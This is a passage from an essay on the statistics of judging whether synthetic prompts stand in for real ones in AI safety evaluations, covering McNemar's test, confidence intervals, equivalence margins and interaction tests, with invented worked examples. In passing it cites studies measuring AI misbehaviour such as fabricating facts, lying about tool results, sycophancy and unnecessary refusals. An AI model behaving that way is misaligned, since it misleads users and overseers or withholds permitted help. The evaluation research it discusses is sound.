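*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a check with more statistical detail. The team tested how reliably models answer questions from company documents, including when two documents contradict each other. Chinese companies' logs supplied only 27 such cases, so the team had a language model write contradictory documents for another 282. On average, 13 models recognised 36.0% of the natural contradictions and 32.2% of the synthetic ones (p = 0.120). The models followed every instruction in 16.0% of the natural cases and 15.6% of the synthetic ones (p = 0.826). Miao and colleagues interpret these two non-significant differences as "successful replication of difficulty".

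Two other measures differed significantly. The documents supported 82.7% of the claims in responses to the natural cases, compared with 68.4% in the synthetic ones, and the models followed 79.3% of individual instructions in the natural cases, compared with 76.7% in the synthetic ones. Miao and colleagues class these as measures of general quality and expect equivalence only on their "core" measures. That distinction is convincing only if they made it before they saw the results.

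Another weakness of the test is that it treats the 13 models as the sample, pairing each model's average on natural cases with its average on synthetic ones. All 13 answered the same 27 natural cases, so if those cases happened to be unusually easy, testing more models would not correct the error. For a single model, a recognition rate of 36% over 27 cases has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

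Miao and colleagues also ran an equivalence test on five of the models to check whether the difference was smaller than a margin fixed in advance, which they set at 20 percentage points. When models follow every instruction in 16% of natural cases, a synthetic rate of 1% or 35% would still count as equivalent. Even the highly significant 14-point drop in supported claims is smaller than the margin. They acknowledge that the natural sample is small.

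Other checks do not measure the behaviour being tested. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), an experiment on content moderation, compared the text of its synthetic social media posts with that of real tweets. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which is not a safety paper, asked a judge to tell real course reviews from synthetic ones. In the final round the judge called almost every review real. It got 26 of the 30 real reviews right and none of the 30 synthetic ones, for an overall accuracy of 43%, close to what guessing would produce. The paper does not claim equivalence.

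| Study | Real and synthetic items | Test or comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 184 matched pairs | Significance test, not named | "No significant differences"; synthetic data is "proper" |
| Miao and colleagues | 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases, not matched | Paired t-test across 13 models; equivalence test with a 20-point margin | "Statistical equivalence" on the core measures |
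| Chalkidis | 120 sets of one real, one templated and one model-written prompt | People and models rank realism | Model-written prompts are "no less realistic" |
| *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* | 700 synthetic posts and 24,783 tweets, not matched | Comparison of the texts | Some departures expected; posts designed to be "realistic enough" |
| *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews | Judge labels each as real or synthetic | Does "not support an equivalence claim" |

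Sample size does little to explain how confident the conclusions are. Miao and colleagues claim equivalence with 27 natural cases, whereas *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of safety filters for cancer patients' search queries, had 90 real queries and claims only that its filters are competitive. It reports that 90 queries could not have shown equivalence within a margin smaller than 0.18, on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. Its claim is about the filters rather than synthetic prompts, but the paper is equally careful about the prompts. It warns that performance on real queries is especially uncertain in one high-urgency category, where 97% of the test queries were synthetic.

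Listing how synthetic and real conversations differ can be more useful than giving an overall verdict on whether they match. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The synthetic speakers disclosed a similar range of personal information, but they mentioned clinical details such as the severity of their depression too often and their background too rarely, and their emotions fluctuated less. A team planning to test a support chatbot would learn from these differences that its synthetic users may make their problems too easy to spot.

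Some comparisons have found large differences between synthetic and real text. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested how well language models classify text as safe or unsafe. The models did well on synthetic hate speech but much worse on real tweets, where they missed statements that were plainly hostile to immigrants. The synthetic and real texts came from separate datasets, so subject matter or labelling may explain part of the gap. The synthetic texts were also not rewrites of the real ones, so this comparison is closer to how Chu and colleagues built their main dataset than the 4chan check is.

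## What a non-significant difference shows

A significance test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, that researchers try to reject. In comparisons of real and synthetic prompts, this is usually the assumption that both kinds have the same average outcome. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a difference is significant when p is below 0.05.

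A p-value of 0.74 means that if the two kinds of prompt were the same, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 74% of the time. It does not mean that they are 74% likely to be the same.

### McNemar's test for yes/no outcomes

When each response is either harmful or not, the usual test for matched pairs comes from McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). It uses only the discordant pairs, in which one response is harmful and the other isn't, because the remaining pairs don't help to show which kind of prompt draws harmful responses more often. If real and synthetic prompts have the same harmful-response rate, the harmful response in a discordant pair is equally likely to come from either prompt.

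The following example is invented, though it has as many pairs as Chu and colleagues' check of forum posts.

| | Synthetic version harmful | Synthetic version not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real version harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Real version not harmful | 17 | 117 | 134 |
| Total | 47 | 137 | 184 |

The harmful-response rate is 27.2% for the real versions and 25.5% for the synthetic ones. Of the 37 discordant pairs, 20 have a harmful response only to the real version and 17 only to the synthetic one. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often 37 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. The chance of 17 heads or fewer is 0.37, and doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.74.

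With larger samples, researchers often use an approximation. If b pairs are harmful only in the real version and c only in the synthetic one, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 3 / √37 = 0.49

which gives p = 0.62. The exact p-value is higher because the exact test is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version would wrongly reject a true null hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test is allowed to do this 5% of the time but averaged only 2%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. In the invented example this gives 0.63.

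The choice between the exact test and the mid-p test makes no difference here, but it can change whether a borderline result is significant. For one study of 161 cancer patients, Fagerland and colleagues got p = 0.053 from the exact test and 0.035 from the mid-p test, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The exact test's caution normally protects readers from false discoveries, but it favours a team that hopes to report no difference, because it makes a significant result less likely.

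### What the confidence interval adds

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true difference. The method behind it produces ranges that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For n matched pairs, the simplest version takes three steps:

1. The difference is (b − c) / n = 3 / 184, or 1.6 percentage points.
2. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(37 − 9/184) / 184, or 3.3 points.
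3. The interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −4.8 to +8.1 points.

Other formulas give slightly different limits; NCSS's *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)*, a software manual, offers four.

The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a harmful-response rate on real prompts anywhere from nearly five points lower to eight points higher. If it were eight points higher, a team relying on the synthetic rate of 25.5% would miss about a quarter of the harmful responses. The test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. With 37 discordant pairs, the gap has to reach 7.1 points to be significant on the exact test, and even a split of 24 to 13, a gap of six points, would have given an exact p of 0.10.

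If the same 20 and 17 discordant pairs had come from 1,840 pairs instead of 184, p would still be 0.74, because McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. But the difference would shrink to 0.2 points, and the interval would run from −0.5 to +0.8. A reader couldn't distinguish the two studies from the p-value alone.

### Scores instead of yes/no outcomes

Chu and colleagues scored each text from 0 to 9, so McNemar's test would not apply. The usual choice is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error. With 184 pairs, the t-test works well even if the differences are fairly skewed.

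The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is an alternative for small samples with a few extreme values, or for scores whose order means more than their size. It ranks the non-zero differences by size, ignoring their sign, then compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. It does not test whether the averages are equal, so it could miss a difference in averages caused by a few real posts that drew far more harmful responses than their rewrites. Those few posts may matter most in a safety study.

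The result of either test depends on how much the differences vary between pairs, which Chu and colleagues don't report. Their largest gap was Vicuna's, at 0.096 tasks out of nine. If the differences had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 2 tasks, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about −0.19 to +0.39. The gap would not be significant, but the harmful-response rate could still differ by up to about four percentage points. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.17, so the gap would be significant but no larger than about two percentage points.

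### Why "not significant" does not mean "the same"

Medical statisticians have long warned against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

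Researchers still often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) found 279 claims of no effect, all defended with non-significant results, in the abstracts of 158 articles in top economics journals between 2020 and 2023. More than 72% of the claims had no qualification about significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind such claims failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible.

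Fitzgerald points out that when researchers want to show that nothing differs, imprecision works in their favor under the usual test. They start by assuming there is no difference, which is the conclusion they hope to reach, and noisier data makes that assumption harder to reject. A team comparing synthetic and real prompts could improve its chances of finding "no significant difference" by using fewer pairs, a less reliable grader or looser matches.

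When a model is very safe, few pairs are discordant, so the test may miss a real difference. With only five discordant pairs, the exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level even if all five go the same way, because the lowest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Real prompts could draw five harmful responses and their synthetic versions none, and the difference would still not be significant.

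### Power calculated after the result

Researchers sometimes defend a non-significant result by calculating the test's statistical power afterwards. For an ordinary significance test, power is the probability of detecting a real difference. It depends on the size of that difference, which researchers don't know, so they calculate "observed power" by assuming that the true difference equals the one in the data.

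*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that calculating observed power adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. A result at exactly p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values give lower power, so a non-significant result can never have high observed power. In the invented example, observed power is about 8%.

The reasoning also leads to a contradiction. Of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power has the smaller p-value, and so provides more evidence against the null hypothesis. Yet advocates of observed power treat that result as better evidence for the null hypothesis.

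Some researchers instead calculate the power to detect a difference large enough to matter. Hoenig and Heisey find the same problem with this approach. In their example, an average of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not rule out a true value of 4, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting one. They conclude that power calculations add no insight once the interval is known.

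Not everyone accepts the broad version of this criticism. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test but argues that people cite the article too widely. Its *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) adds that researchers are too uncritical, by comparison, of power calculations made before a study. The disagreement makes little practical difference for prompt comparisons if the team reports an interval. If it doesn't, a reader can still use the number of pairs and a plausible share of discordant ones to estimate what the study could have detected, though this estimate can't replace the missing interval.

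### Several models, none significant

Chu and colleagues found no significant difference for any of nine models, but nine weak tests can all miss the same difference. Altman and Bland give the example of drugs given after a heart attack to dissolve blood clots. Only five of 24 trials found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the trials were non-significant, doctors took a long time to recognise the treatment's value.

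Several non-significant results can together be good evidence of a difference. Suppose each of nine models gives harmful responses to real prompts three percentage points more often than to synthetic ones, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Each test alone gives p = 0.36. If the nine results are independent, their average is still three points, but its standard error is 1.1 points and p is about 0.006.

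Results from different models are not independent when every model answers the same posts, as the 13 models did in Miao and colleagues' check. The direction of the differences is still worth checking, and in Chu and colleagues' study it varied from model to model, which is mildly reassuring.

Correcting for the number of tests makes the problem worse. Researchers who run nine tests often lower the threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.006 to avoid false alarms. With 37 discordant pairs, this raises the smallest significant gap from 7.1 to 10.3 points. The correction makes sense when a team claims to have found a difference, but it lowers the standard of proof for claiming there is none.

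### Averages that hide disagreement

In another invented set of 184 pairs, 46 produce a harmful response only in the real version, 46 only in the synthetic version, 46 in both and 46 in neither. The harmful-response rate is 50% for both versions, so the difference is zero and p is 1, even though the two versions give different results in half the pairs.

The disagreement widens the interval to about ten points either side of zero. Collecting a hundred times as many pairs would narrow it to one point either side, but half of the pairs would still disagree.

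Disagreement between the real and synthetic versions of the posts is harmless if two runs of the real posts disagree just as often. If repeated runs mostly agree, the model is behaving differently on the two versions of particular posts, and the differences happen to cancel out.

For example, 46 real posts might use slang that hides the danger from the model, while the synthetic versions spell it out and get a refusal. Another 46 might be so aggressive that the model refuses, while the politer synthetic versions get harmful help. Suppose the team then adds a system prompt that explains the slang. The model stops giving harmful responses to the first group of real posts, so the rate of harmful responses to real prompts falls from 50% to 25%. The rate on the synthetic versions stays at 50% because they contained no slang. If the team tested only the synthetic versions, it would wrongly conclude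 that the system prompt does nothing.

Differences that cancel out therefore weaken the effect claim most, but they can also undermine the ranking claim. If a second model already understands the slang but otherwise behaves like the first, it is 25 points safer on real prompts and tied with it on synthetic ones. The rate claim still holds for the first model on these posts, but only while the two groups stay the same size. If slang becomes more common, the rates will diverge.

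Errors can cancel in forecasts too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often new OpenAI models would misbehave by having them respond to conversations from earlier models. Some errors came from using older conversations, and others from differences between the test setup and the live service. The researchers note that these errors can partly cancel, so an accurate overall forecast doesn't mean that both kinds were small.

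### A non-significant result from OpenAI

One non-significant result in the same paper would be easy to over-read. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, to see whether researchers outside OpenAI could use the method. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, so the team graded the responses both with and without the reasoning, on types of misalignment such as fabricating facts or lying about the results of tools. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. This difference was not significant (p = 0.115).

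That p-value comes from a one-sided paired t-test on negative log-likelihood, not from a direct comparison of the two factors. Negative log-likelihood penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the counts later seen in real use. A two-sided test would give p = 0.23. The paper tracks nine types of misalignment in three models but doesn't state how many values went into the test.

The 95% interval implied by the p-value is similar whether it is calculated for 9 values or 27. It would run from about 0.7 times the observed difference, in favour of grading without the reasoning, to about 2.7 times the observed difference, in favour of grading with it. The result is therefore consistent with access to the reasoning having no effect, and also with an effect much larger than the one observed. A gap of similar size (1.75 against 2.44) was highly significant in another of the paper's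 comparisons, which covered all the tracked types of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues expect the importance of access to vary between types of misalignment, and conclude only that public conversations can help outside researchers estimate risks even without access. The errors of 2.5 and 3.1 support this conclusion better than the p-value does, because they show that the forecasts were roughly informative either way. A team that cited p = 0.115 to show that graders don't need the reasoning would be making the same mistake as the researchers in the bleeding trial.

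### When a non-significant result is informative

Non-significant results can still be useful. Hoenig and Heisey argue that if all the values the data fail to reject are close to zero, a researcher can be confident that the true value is too. Burton, writing for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, similarly argues that when a large body of evidence shows no detectable difference, reviewers can reasonably conclude that any effect of a treatment is trivially small and that further studies are unnecessary.

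A team that reports no significant difference can best defend its conclusion by showing that the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter. The invented study with 1,840 pairs does this for most purposes, since it rules out differences of more than about a point. The one with 184 pairs does so only if an error of eight points would be acceptable.

A narrow interval can be reassuring even when the difference is significant. Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points in mood, with p = 0.42 and a 90% interval from −0.99 to 0.35, which is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, p falls to 0.003 and the interval runs from −0.50 to −0.14. The larger sample gives clear evidence of a difference, but also evidence that it is smaller than half a point. The researchers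 in the example had decided that differences below half a point were too small to matter.

The team also needs an interval that matches the claim it wants to make. A narrow interval for the difference between real and synthetic rates under one system prompt supports the rate claim under that prompt. For the effect claim, the team must measure how much the new system prompt changes the rate on real prompts, subtract the change on synthetic prompts, and calculate an interval for the result. This interval is usually wider because it combines the noise from four rates instead of two.

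The equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter, determines how narrow an interval needs to be. A team that chooses the margin after seeing its interval can make almost any result look like agreement.

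## Testing for equivalence instead of difference

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption of a significance test. It assumes that real and synthetic prompts differ by at least the equivalence margin, and a team can claim equivalence only if its data are good enough to reject that assumption. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to score translations, describes this as shifting the burden of proof. Having too few pairs or an unreliable grader therefore makes it harder for the team to claim equivalence.

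### From drug trials to psychology

No finite sample can prove that two averages are exactly equal. In 1954, the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann therefore proposed testing whether the averages differ by no more than the "smallest difference of practical interest", according to Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*.

Drug researchers developed the idea further. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has to show that the body absorbs similar amounts of both, which is called bioequivalence. Under an older method, the power approach, the company could claim equivalence if an ordinary significance test gave a non-significant result and the study had at least 80% power to detect a 20% difference. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann of the US Food and Drug Administration compared this method with a pair of one-sided tests and found the pair better. One fault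 of the power approach is that more precise data can turn a pass into a fail, because a trivial difference becomes significant.

Lakens published a primer on Schuirmann's method for psychologists in 2017. Many psychologists were repeating published experiments whose findings they suspected were wrong, including Daryl Bem's studies that seemed to show people predicting the future. An equivalence test could show that any effect was too small to matter.

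### The two one-sided tests

Let δ be the true difference between the harmful-response rates on real and synthetic prompts, and m the margin. The assumption that the rates differ by at least m splits into two null hypotheses:

- δ ≤ −m, so the real rate is lower by at least the margin
- δ ≥ +m, so the real rate is higher by at least the margin

If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

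z_L = (d + m) / SE

z_U = (d − m) / SE

At the usual 5% level, the team rejects the first hypothesis if z_L is above 1.645 and the second if z_U is below −1.645. It can claim equivalence only if it rejects both. (For averages of scores in small samples, the cut-offs come from the t-distribution and are slightly larger.)

In the invented data with 184 pairs, d is 1.6 percentage points and SE is 3.3. With a margin of 5 points, z_L is 2.01 (p = 0.02) and z_U is −1.02 (p = 0.15). The team can rule out a real rate 5 points lower than the synthetic one, but not one 5 points higher. With a margin of 10 points, z_L is 3.52 and z_U is −2.53, so the team can reject both hypotheses. Researchers usually report only the larger p-value, here 0.006, because both tests have to succeed.

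A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer more quickly. The prompts count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. Here it runs from −3.8 to +7.1 points, so the difference is not significant, and the prompts count as equivalent within 10 points but not within 5.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error on its own side. Running two tests does not require a correction, because the team must reject both hypotheses to claim equivalence. If the real rate is 5 points higher, the team will wrongly reject the second hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and having to reject the first as well can only lower the chance of a false claim. Miao and colleagues used a stricter interval than necessary, requiring the 95% interval to lie inside their 20-point margin.

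### Four possible results

A team can run both the significance test and the equivalence test on the same data. The table gives an invented example of each combination of results, with a margin of 5 points. The split is the number of discordant pairs in which only the real prompt got a harmful response, followed by the number in which only the synthetic prompt did.

| Significance test | Equivalence test | Example and 90% interval | Conclusion |
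|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant | 1,840 pairs, split 20 to 17: −0.4 to +0.7 points | Any difference is smaller than the margin |
| Not significant | Not significant | 184 pairs, split 20 to 17: −3.8 to +7.1 points | Inconclusive |
| Significant | Significant | 1,840 pairs, split 200 to 150: +1.0 to +4.4 points | There is a difference, but it is smaller than the margin |
| Significant | Not significant | 184 pairs, split 28 to 12: +3.1 to +14.3 points | There is a difference, and it may be large enough to matter |

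Large studies often produce the result in the third row. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on 900 matched pairs of English and Korean puzzles. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages on McNemar's test, but their gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared versions of a language model by their prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five of the ten pairs of versions were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all ten were.

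One option is to base the margin on the effect that the main experiment claims. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models in one group behaved alike. The gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points, so it used a margin of 5 and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. In Lalwani and Salam's study of support chatbots, strongly validating instructions lowered one safety score by 0.38 points on synthetic messages. If someone repeated the study with real messages, a margin of 0.38 for the difference between the two effects would be useless, because the effect on real messages could be close to zero and still pass. With a margin of 0.19, passing would mean that the effect on real messages was at least half as large as the effect on synthetic ones.

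*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of models' reasoning, used an equivalence margin that was too wide. The margin was 5 points, which was also the paper's threshold for the effect it was meant to rule out. The paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of that size.

For a claim about how two models rank, the equivalence margin should be no more than half the gap between their synthetic rates. If model A has a synthetic rate of 10% and model B has one of 14%, and each is less than 2 points from that model's real rate, then A's real rate is below 12% and B's is above 12%.

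The margin can also be based on the noise in the measurements. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators, and sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variation among the humans. A team testing prompts could run each real post twice and base the margin on the typical difference between the two runs.

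A margin based on the difference between two runs on the same real prompts doesn't require synthetic prompts to match real ones more closely than real ones match themselves. But it rewards noise, since an erratic model or grader produces a wide margin. The margin also shrinks as the sample grows. If two runs of 184 posts disagree on 20 of them, their rates will typically differ by about 2.4 percentage points. With ten times as many posts and the same share of disagreements, the typical difference is 0.8 points. The confidence interval shrinks at the same rate, so collecting more data never makes the test easier to pass. Noise is more useful for checking whether a margin is achievable. With 20 disagreements in 184 posts, even a perfect average match would have a 90% interval of about 4 points either side of zero, so the team would need more posts to pass with a smaller margin.

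The margin can also come from the decision at stake. Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if fewer than 3% of messages about self-harm get a harmful response. It could require a rate of at most 1% on synthetic prompts and set a margin of 2 points, so that the real rate stays below 3% if the two rates differ by less than the margin. Medicine has methods for finding the smallest change that matters. Button and colleagues (2015) compared patients' scores on a depression questionnaire with their own reports of whether they felt better, and estimated that the smallest change that mattered was a 17.5% reduction in score. There is no agreed figure like this for harmful-response rates.

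Many papers set the equivalence margin by convention instead. *GENIE* (2026), which tests whether paraphrasing changes a measure of novelty, uses a fifth of a standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is also about a fifth of a standard deviation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses 0.25 points on a five-point scale, where the common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed 0.44. Its 90% interval, from 0.002 to 0.229, fell just within the margin.

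Conventional margins are easy to fix in advance, but they do little to reflect what matters in a particular study. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends setting margins in the original units, because a margin in standard deviations depends on an estimate from the same data, which slightly biases the test. A margin in standard deviations can also give absurd results for yes/no outcomes. At a harmful-response rate of 2%, a fifth of a standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points, so synthetic prompts that never drew a harmful response could count as equivalent to real prompts that drew one 2% of the time.

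The effect or the decision is therefore the better basis for setting the margin in safety experiments, because either one ties the margin to a conclusion that would change if the synthetic prompts were wrong.

### Rare behaviours need a ratio

A fixed margin in percentage points can also allow large relative errors when the behaviour is rare. If real prompts draw harmful responses 0.5% of the time and synthetic prompts 0.1%, the difference is 0.4 points, which is inside a margin of 1 point. But for a service that receives a million such messages, an estimate based on the synthetic prompts would be 1,000 harmful responses when the true number was 5,000.

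The team can instead set limits on the ratio of the real rate to the synthetic one. Drug regulators commonly require the 90% confidence interval for a ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 0.80 is 1/1.25, the logarithms of these limits are symmetric around zero, at −0.223 and +0.223. The team can then run the usual two one-sided tests on the logarithm of the ratio.

For matched pairs, the standard error of this logarithm is approximately √((b + c) / (x × y)), where b + c is the number of discordant pairs, and x and y are the numbers of harmful responses to real and synthetic prompts. In the invented data, it is √(37 / (50 × 47)), or 0.125. The ratio is 1.06, with a 90% interval of 0.87 to 1.31, so the prompts are not equivalent within these limits, although they are equivalent within 10 percentage points.

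A ratio can also differ significantly from 1 and still be close enough to count as equivalent. *Equivalence Tests*, part of the manual for the statistical software marginaleffects, compares concentrations of a substance in pigs on two diets. The ratio of about 0.88 differs significantly from 1 (p = 0.015) but is equivalent within the 0.80–1.25 limits (p = 0.039).

Estimating a ratio precisely requires a reasonable number of harmful responses. If only four real and four synthetic prompts draw a harmful response, all in different pairs, the ratio is 1 but its 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.2. If either set draws none, this formula does not work. For rare behaviours, a team may have to accept wider limits, such as a factor of two in either direction, and explain why they are good enough.

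### One-sided questions and other intervals

A company using synthetic prompts for a safety check may not mind if the prompts overstate the harmful-response rate, as long as they don't understate it by much. It can then test only the second null hypothesis, that the real rate is higher than the synthetic rate by at least the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, because they use it to show that a new treatment is not noticeably worse than an existing one.

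In the invented data, the upper end of the 90% interval is 7.1 points, so the company could claim that synthetic prompts understate the real rate by less than 8 points, but could not claim less than 5. Ignoring one direction reduces the sample size needed, from 88 to 70 participants per group in an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*.

A non-inferiority test is less suitable for research that compares models. If synthetic prompts exaggerate the harm from one model but not another, the safer model can rank last. The team also has to choose the test's direction before seeing the data, since otherwise it could pick whichever direction gives the better result.

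The simple confidence interval becomes unreliable when few pairs are discordant. With no discordant pairs, its standard error is zero, so 184 pairs would appear to prove equivalence within any margin, however small. Toshiro Tango's score interval (1998) avoids this. For each possible value of the true difference, it estimates how much the results would vary if that value were correct, and keeps the values compatible with the data. With no discordant pairs in 184, the 90% score interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 points. For the original invented data it runs from −3.9 to +7.2, almost the same as the simple interval, so the choice of interval matters mainly for very safe models.

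A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of which differences were plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. The team sets a region of practical equivalence, which plays the same role as the margin, and checks whether the most credible values all lie inside it. With a very broad prior, the invented data give a probability of about 82% that the true difference is within 5 points and over 99% that it is within 10. Many readers will find these probabilities easier to understand than two p-values.

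*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* shows that the Bayesian and one-sided methods usually agree when the prior is broad and the intervals have the same width. The Bayesian method's main advantage is that it can use reliable earlier evidence, which helps when data are scarce. But a team that already believes its synthetic prompts are realistic could build that belief into the prior, so it should also report the result under more sceptical priors. The team still has to justify its region of practical equivalence.

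### The effect claim needs a test of the interaction

Statisticians call the difference between two effects an interaction. In the earlier example of synthetic set R, the warm system prompt added 10 points on real prompts but only 2 on synthetic ones, so the interaction is 8 points. The null hypothesis is that the interaction, whether positive or negative, is at least as large as the margin.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes this test for researchers who want to replace human participants with models. The test compares the effect measured in the models' answers with the effect measured in people's. The paper suggests a margin of 0.01 for responses on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be one percentage point for a harmful-response rate, which is very strict.

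With matched pairs, the team collects four responses per pair, one to each version of the post under each system prompt, and uses them to calculate one value of the interaction. Suppose the values from 184 pairs have a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 60 points. The 90% interval then runs from about −6 to +8 points, so the team cannot claim that the effects are equivalent within 5 points.

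Showing equivalence separately under each system prompt doesn't establish that changing the system prompt has a similar effect on real and synthetic prompts. If the real rate is 4 points below the synthetic rate under the plain prompt and 4 points above it under the warm one, both differences are inside a 5-point margin, but the effects differ by 8 points. Finding a significant effect in the same direction on both sets isn't enough either, because one effect could be several times larger than the other.

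### A safety evaluation with a margin fixed in advance

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports one of the more careful equivalence tests in recent safety research. It tested whether models answer as safely inside a scaffold, a program that may call the model several times or give it tools, as they do when asked directly. It did not compare real and synthetic prompts. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, both directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the 60,112 scored responses.

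Averaged over all results, the ReAct scaffold, which lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer also lowered it by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28) were inside the equivalence margin. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls, lowered the share by 7.3 points and clearly failed the equivalence test.

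The results for individual benchmarks are less reassuring, since only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed. The critic scaffold lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised it on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +2.1 that extended slightly beyond the margin. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. With slightly more data, the average might have passed despite these large, opposite changes in individual models.

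Gringras tested for interactions and found strong evidence that the scaffolds' effects differed between models and between benchmarks. A comparison of real and synthetic prompts also needs to test for interactions, because equivalence on average over nine models or ten categories of harm does not establish equivalence for any single model or category.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) applied an equivalence test to real questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and synthetic questions written by two language models. Two language models scored the questions, and the study compared the real and synthetic ones both in matched pairs and as whole sets. It tested whether the questions were of similar quality, but not whether models behaved the same way when answering them.

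### Objections

Critics can reasonably call margins arbitrary, and Fitzgerald accepts that the margin is a "subjective judgment call". But a team that reports "no significant difference" and then uses its synthetic prompts has also decided that the remaining error is acceptable, without saying how large it might be. Readers can disagree with an explicit margin, and they can apply their own if the paper gives the interval or the smallest margin that would have passed. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this for comparisons between models on 635 rules. One system passed at the planned 5-point margin against GPT-5.2 but needed a 7-point margin against Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper reports as near-parity rather than a match.

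A team can also check that its margin isn't too wide by including a case that should fail. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a version of the model with a clearly different design. Its 90% interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025, partly outside the 0.03 margin that all the other pairs had met. In a prompt study, a set of crude templates could be the case that should fail.

A more serious worry is that researchers will choose the margin after seeing the result. Publishing the margin beforehand, as Gringras did, prevents this, but few researchers do so. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

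The data can still be useful if nobody fixed a margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed, but calls these figures "exclusion bounds" instead of claiming equivalence. In one repeat experiment with 33 items, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive. Similarly, the invented study could report that it rules out differences of more than about 7 points, and leave readers to decide whether that is enough.

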